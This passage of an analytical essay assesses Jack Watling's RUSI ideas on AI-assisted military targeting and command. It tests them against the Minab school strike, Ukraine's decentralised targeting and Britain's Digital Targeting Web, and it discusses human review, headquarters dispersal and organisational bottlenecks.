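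RUSI published both commentaries, but Watling wrote neither, and they explain the strike differently. Hüsch and colleagues blame human error. They say people failed to keep the intelligence up to date, and that cuts to the Pentagon's civilian protection work probably made this worse. They think AI tools almost certainly played some part in preparing the strike, but say commanders, analysts and technicians must answer for it.

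Oktenli focuses on why nobody caught the old data. He compares the campaign with Operation Midnight Hammer, the US attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, for which planners had spent years matching weapons to targets. He argues that in 2026, compressing the targeting cycle to seconds removed the time when someone would have checked the data. He accepts that a few nuclear sites were easier to handle than a thousand targets. But the school was not hard to find, and he says no step in the process required anyone to check that the information was still true.

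Both explanations could be true, because an old record can cause an error that a hurried review then misses. But reviewers probably had more than "seconds". Bloomberg's investigation, quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, found that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets within days. Similar work had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts.

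A few days can be enough to look at a recent image of each building, if there are enough reviewers. If the review covered 1,000 targets in five days, it would cover 200 a day. Twenty reviewers working ten hours a day could spend an hour on each target, while five could spend 15 minutes. These staffing figures are invented, but they show why the speed of the strikes is weak evidence of the quality of the review.

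Oktenli's point about the missing check is therefore more convincing than his point about seconds. Calling the strike a human error is also reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the process let the error through. AI can't be blamed for all of it either. He notes that US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 on mistaken information, long before these tools existed. Tollast and colleagues also find it hard to separate the effect of digital targeting in Iran from that of the Pentagon's decision to cut its civilian protection offices.

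The Minab strike is an imperfect test of Watling's ideas, because he was writing mainly about armies that need to find moving vehicles, and Minab was a cruise missile attack on a building. But it does show that human approval alone is a weak safeguard. The strike went ahead even though U.S. officers supposedly reviewed every target, the kind of human-in-the-loop control that Watling considers too slow for most tasks.

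It also exposes a gap in how he treats old data. He wants every detection to include a time, which works well for a lorry that may drive away. But a building's location remains correct for years, even after soldiers have moved out and children have moved in. Confirming a building's current use would be a good candidate for the processes he says need human judgment.

### "Automation by default"

Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web, a set of systems meant to connect its sensors and weapons. Tollast and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence's targeting staff showed slides at an industry event in March 2026 listing "automation by default, human by exception" as one of their principles.

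The slogan sounds like Watling's human on the loop, but he limits that arrangement to some tasks, while the slogan has no stated limit. "Automation" is also vague here, since it could mean copying coordinates from one system to another or choosing what to attack. The slogan comes from a slide for companies, not from official British policy, which calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". It is more worrying that practitioners told Tollast and colleagues different things about how automation would change their own jobs.

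The same authors describe how the new network could allow a kill chain with no person in it. A satellite would detect a target, and a drone would investigate and send the coordinates straight to an artillery unit. Watling's 2023 design would put an operator between the drone's classifier and the network, and normally headquarters staff between the network and the guns.

Another principle on the slides was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues object that safeguards add steps, which slow a process down even when software carries them out. Some practitioners told them that safeguards were an unacceptable risk when fighting enemies who ignore the rules. But checking also has military value, because an army that fires at decoys soon runs short of missiles.

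Planners can save some time by listing protected sites and settling the rules before a war, so that staff don't have to debate each case under fire. Oktenli similarly recommends that human judgment come before the operation. But these early checks go out of date too, so someone has to keep rechecking the list in case a barracks has become a school.

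## What changes for commanders and their headquarters?

Watling thinks faster data should speed up only some of a headquarters' work. Directing strikes benefits from speed, but deciding what a force should do next depends more on timing. He wants different staff to do these two jobs, on different networks. He also expects AI to let headquarters become smaller and more dispersed. His later writing and research by his RUSI colleagues suggest that this will depend at least as much on how armies organise themselves as on their software.

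### Timing and speed

Watling separates command from control, though militaries usually treat "command and control" as a single term. Command means forming a purpose and conveying it to the troops, and control means directing how they carry out plans to achieve it.

Directing fire is control. The work can be technically difficult, but each task is clear, and a delay of minutes can ruin it because the target moves. In command, giving an order at the right moment matters more than deciding quickly, because a unit takes the same time to travel from A to B however quickly the commander decided to send it. The commander must also work out how to beat an enemy who is moving too, explain the plan well enough for subordinates to improvise, and choose when to use the reserves.

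This distinction helps in judging claims that the faster side wins. *Underground op at Charing Cross*, an article in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, quotes Ian Blair, a technical adviser on the Army's AI-powered Asgard targeting system. He says that if an enemy soldier takes five minutes to find and kill British troops, the troops have to find and kill the enemy in four. That is good advice for an artillery battery, but it doesn't help a general decide when to commit the reserves.

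Speed can still help a commander indirectly. If staff can prepare an order in an hour instead of a day, the commander can wait longer for better information before deciding.

Because the two jobs differ, Watling thinks a single network for the whole army would be a mistake. He proposes three, with data able to pass between them:

| Network | Who uses it | What it mainly carries | Acceptable delay |
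|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile ad hoc network | Troops near each other | Positions and detections | Moderate |
| Kill web | Sensors, fire control staff and weapons crews | Priority targets and fire orders | Very short |
| Combat cloud | Commanders and their staffs | Orders, maps, intelligence and reports | Long |

The combat cloud is a shared data store that users reach mainly by satellite. Watling gives the example of four hidden supply lorries whose crews connect at an agreed time, download an order and a route, then disconnect and drive off. The headquarters doesn't have to be online at the same moment, so an enemy has fewer chances to jam the exchange.

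### Scattering the staff

The threat from long-range missiles pushes headquarters to spread out, but the people, computers and electricity needed for analysis are easier to provide in one place. Watling notes the irony that much of the demand for fast analysis comes from directing such missiles.

Watling proposes spreading out the command staff. Intelligence officers might work in two or three hidden sites, such as underground car parks, with planners elsewhere and some analysts in the home country. The commander would travel with a small planning group in two or three vehicles, because commanders need to meet the troops they lead.

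AI would reduce the number of people needed at each site. It could use the terrain and the enemy's strength to draft a scheme of manoeuvre, which is a plan for how units will move and fight. It could also turn planning data into a separate briefing pack for each subordinate, which staffs have never had time to do by hand.

The fire control headquarters would stay closer together. Watling estimates that it would fit into ten vehicle-mounted containers, plus seven support vehicles. It could hide in a requisitioned supermarket depot, with fibre-optic cables running to antennas some distance away. The seventeen vehicles would still be a valuable target if the enemy found them. Watling gives no headcount, so it is hard to tell how much smaller this headquarters would be than current ones.

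Watling admits that scattering the staff makes their work more difficult. When the network fails, people in one building can still talk in person, but scattered teams cannot. Teams can also stop consulting each other. A commander with a question about the enemy's intentions may guess instead of waiting for the intelligence team to reply. The team hears nothing, assumes nobody needs it and offers less, so it gets even fewer questions. Watling wants teams to look for ways to help without waiting for instructions. He compares the chief of staff's old role to an orchestra conductor's and the new one to that of a jazz band's sound technician.

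Armies have been slow to give up big headquarters. Huge command posts, nicknamed "TOC Mahals" (TOC stands for "tactical operations center"), remain common in major US Army training events, according to a War on the Rocks article. Most exercises reward good staff procedure more than survival, so units have little reason to practise with smaller ones.

Britain tried a different approach in May 2026, when NATO's Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, which the British Army leads, set up its headquarters on disused Underground platforms at Charing Cross in London. The British Army's *Deep Underground* says the exercise tested whether the corps could command operations involving around 100,000 personnel. Staff used the Asgard Decide program, which can cut 1,000 images of important targets to the 20 that matter. *Soldier* reports that the program can do days of headquarters work in hours, but gives no measurements.

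Soldier's reporter saw far fewer people than in the tented headquarters of the past, but The Aviationist's *Disused London Tube Platforms Double As NATO Command Centre* (2026) puts the staff at 500. That may be fewer than the corps once needed, though neither account gives an earlier figure. The headquarters protects its staff by hiding hundreds of people under one station, whereas Watling proposes dispersing them.

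### When generals can see everything

Better data creates a temptation for senior officers. Watling imagines a divisional commander worried about a gap in reconnaissance. Under the old system, the staff would look for a spare unit or ask the subordinate commander responsible for the area to cover the gap. That officer could object that moving troops would endanger another task, or ask for more resources. Meanwhile, the reconnaissance troops would keep working, unaware of the discussion.

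On the new network, the divisional commander can find a reconnaissance unit on the map and send it an order directly. This fills the gap, but the unit's own commander no longer knows what the troops are doing or why. Watling calls this "dangerous", but he doesn't want to block such orders altogether, because a strict hierarchy moves data slowly and is easier to disrupt.

Watling's remedy is command discipline, which means that senior officers don't direct small units just because they can see them. They also need to limit their questions. Commanders can use modern sensors to answer almost any question about where the enemy is, so a curious general could tie up every drone and fill the network with the results.

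Watling also gives an example of using the data well. A commander who sees the enemy preparing to attack along the boundary between two formations can warn both, decide whether to send attack aircraft or reserves, and start planning for after the battle, while the officers on the ground still run the fight.

The war in Ukraine has shown that the danger is real. *Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations*, an article for the Australian Army by a British observer of the war, reports that Ukraine's top general, Oleksandr Syrskyi, often gives orders directly to battalion and company commanders. When senior commanders do this, units start waiting for instructions. The headquarters in between become passive and struggle to regain control once the general's attention moves on. The article describes the harm Watling predicted in his 2023 paper, but it builds on the same ideas,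 so it isn't an independent test of them.

Generals sometimes need to step in, because a higher headquarters may see a danger that the units below it can't. For example, a company that breaks through enemy lines may advance beyond the area where friendly jamming protects it from drones. If its battalion can't see the edge of that area but a higher headquarters can, the higher headquarters should warn the company.

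A workable rule would be to share warnings and support freely but send orders through the unit's own commander, except in an emergency. Software could help by copying that commander into any order that skips a level. Watling relies mainly on training and culture, which may not be enough when a general under pressure is watching live video of troops in trouble.

### Who should control the weapons?

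Although Watling wants generals to leave small units alone, he usually wants one headquarters to control fire. He makes an exception for guns assigned to support a battalion. Apart from the risk of false alarms, his main reason is that good missiles are scarce. A battalion doesn't know what is approaching from beyond its view or whether other units are in worse trouble, so it would probably fire the missiles at whatever was in front of it. If it sent its requests straight to the guns, headquarters would also learn less about the battle.

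Ukrainian units coordinate more of their targeting directly with each other. According to *Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations*, units can log in to most of the drone feeds at their own level or below. An artillery battery can therefore fire at a target that another unit's drone has found, without passing requests up and down the hierarchy. Companies and battlegroups can strike up to 15 km away, and brigades up to 40 km.

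Near Pokrovsk in January 2025, a drone unit needed eight hours for a two-hour operation because neighbouring units were jamming its signals. But Watling thinks a higher headquarters would do worse at managing all the jammers than the units themselves, because the volume of requests would overwhelm it. Neighbouring companies interfere with each other less when they coordinate directly.

Tollast and colleagues worry about the opposite problem. If every unit strikes whatever it finds, an army may wear the enemy down without defeating it. They cite some evidence from Ukraine that hunting for drone crews can divert reconnaissance from more valuable targets, such as supply hubs. A corps might do more against the drones by destroying the railway yards and bridges their crews depend on.

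Both arguments are convincing if armies divide control according to how scarce the weapons are. Local units can control shells and cheap drones, while a higher headquarters controls the long-range missiles. Watling's exception for close-support guns is consistent with this division. Ukraine's experience suggests that the exception should cover much more of the fighting than he allowed for in 2023.

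### Fewer people, or people in different places?

In 2024, Watling argued that automation does not let armies manage with fewer soldiers. In June 2022 he had travelled with a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit that needed eight people in a convoy of vehicles to fly one autonomous drone over Russian positions. The eight included an operator, a technician, a communications specialist and soldiers to guard the team. Other specialists surveyed the radio spectrum to plan the flight and analysed the pictures afterwards.

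The American Reaper drone followed a similar pattern. At first it seemed to reduce staffing, because it needed fewer crews than the aircraft that would have provided the same coverage. Then the US military realised that the drone could collect radio signals as well as images over a much wider area, and that analysts were needed to study them. By the 2010s, keeping one Reaper on watch over an area, known as an orbit, could involve as many as 150 people. Automated analysis later reduced that number, but it remained well above what earlier aerial reconnaissance had required.

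This appears to contradict Watling's 2023 claim that AI will shrink headquarters. The two claims are consistent if the 2023 one is about how many people work close enough together for one missile to hit them, and the other is about how many the whole army employs. A headquarters can get smaller while the army hires more technicians, signallers and cyber defenders elsewhere. Watling made a similar point in 2024, when he said that a handful of people can direct a large air defence network but many more must keep it connected.

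In the Reaper case, software did replace some analysts, as Watling predicted in 2023, but only after the drone had created work for many more. His arguments therefore suggest that headquarters will become harder to hit, but they are weak grounds for cutting the size of an army.

Even a smaller headquarters isn't guaranteed. *Dynamic Support Relationships* compares three company command posts that its author visited:

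- In October 2021, a Western company had a small post with a couple of laptops and a paper-style map board, which staff updated from radio reports.
- In March 2024, another company from the same country had much more digital equipment. Its post had grown considerably and needed almost constant contact with its units.
- In February 2024, a Ukrainian company had a comparable amount of information to the digitised Western one, but only six people and very little radio traffic.

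Watling attributes the difference to Ukrainian units sharing data directly with their neighbours. Three visits can't prove this, and he says Ukrainian units vary. But the comparison does show that new equipment can make a headquarters bigger if the army keeps its old structure.

### Can AI do more than basic staff work?

Watling wrote in 2023 that AI would help most with basic functions, not with "complex decision support tools". Much of what militaries have since described involves basic functions. Asgard Decide sorts images and combines data that staff used to look up on several terminals. NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that a NATO training centre plans to use the alliance's version of Maven to generate content for a 2027 exercise.

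The judgment is harder with planning tools. In RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (November 2026), Noah Sylvia reports that more Ukrainian teams are experimenting with software that suggests courses of action. He finds the tools promising but useful only with enough relevant data, trained staff and a sufficiently capable model, conditions he says are rare.

Watling had already counted drafting a scheme of manoeuvre as basic work, provided that a person chose between the options and adjusted the result, so these experiments don't contradict him. But they suggest that even basic work is harder to automate in a war than he implied, because the software needs reliable data from units that are moving, hiding and being jammed.

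His doubts about complex decisions are more likely to go out of date. He was writing within a year of ChatGPT's release, and language models have become far more capable since. *AI Is Set to Radically Transform Military Command Structures*, by an international relations scholar and US Army reserve officer, argues that AI agents can take over routine staff tasks and allow smaller command posts. Better models could remove one obstacle Sylvia identifies, but they wouldn't supply missing data or train the staff. There is little public evidence of how well the newest models advise a commander on when to commit reserves, so Watling's caution on that point is largely untested.

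### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain's Digital Targeting Web suggests that organisation is holding armies back more than software is. In RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* (October 2025), Sylvia and Major Laurence Thomson found that the armed forces already had most of the technology they needed, but in separate systems. Cyber and Specialist Operations Command leads the work but has limited power to make others follow. Another group handles technical delivery, and each service improves its own targeting.

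Sylvia and Thomson wrote that the teams would have no dedicated funds until 2027, the year the government had promised to deliver the web. Rozouvan reports in *UK DIP 2026* that the government allocated £1.8 billion in June 2026, on top of more than £1 billion pledged a year earlier.

It is still unclear who is in charge of the project, despite its increased funding. Sylvia returned to the project in RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (November 2026) and judged that it had strong foundations, but his first recommendation was still to give its leaders more authority and resources. He also called on the project to publish common technical standards and address its shortage of digital skills.

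Some of the obstacles are technical. In 2025, the Ministry of Defence's cloud for secret data appeared to have missed two deadlines, and its new communications network was running late. But Sylvia and Thomson also found that the ministry didn't have a clear picture of its own digital systems, a problem that buying another AI program wouldn't fix.

The hardest change may be political. Tollast and colleagues explain that ministers and senior officials got used to following sensitive operations closely during the campaigns against terrorist groups, when staff could spend weeks planning a strike. In a war with hundreds of strikes a day, middle-ranking and even junior officers would have to make most decisions. Existing rules allow this, so they see the problem as one of "habit and culture". Watling's command discipline would in effect have to extend to ministers, who would have to accept the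 political consequences of strikes they hadn't approved.

This is good evidence that organisation is the main bottleneck in Britain, but it is narrower than the number of publications suggests, because Sylvia wrote or co-wrote all three of these RUSI studies. Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales funded the study Sylvia wrote with Tollast, although RUSI says it retains its independence. The UK government's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) offers some support from outside RUSI, since its six challenges include isolated data, integration and skills.

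Progress will be hard to judge without clear goals. In an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* page, a minister said the first version, due in 2026, will digitise selected targeting processes, but gave no date for the full system. Sylvia and Thomson expect the real test to come at NATO's Steadfast Defender exercise in 2027, when British forces will have to show that their separate systems work together.
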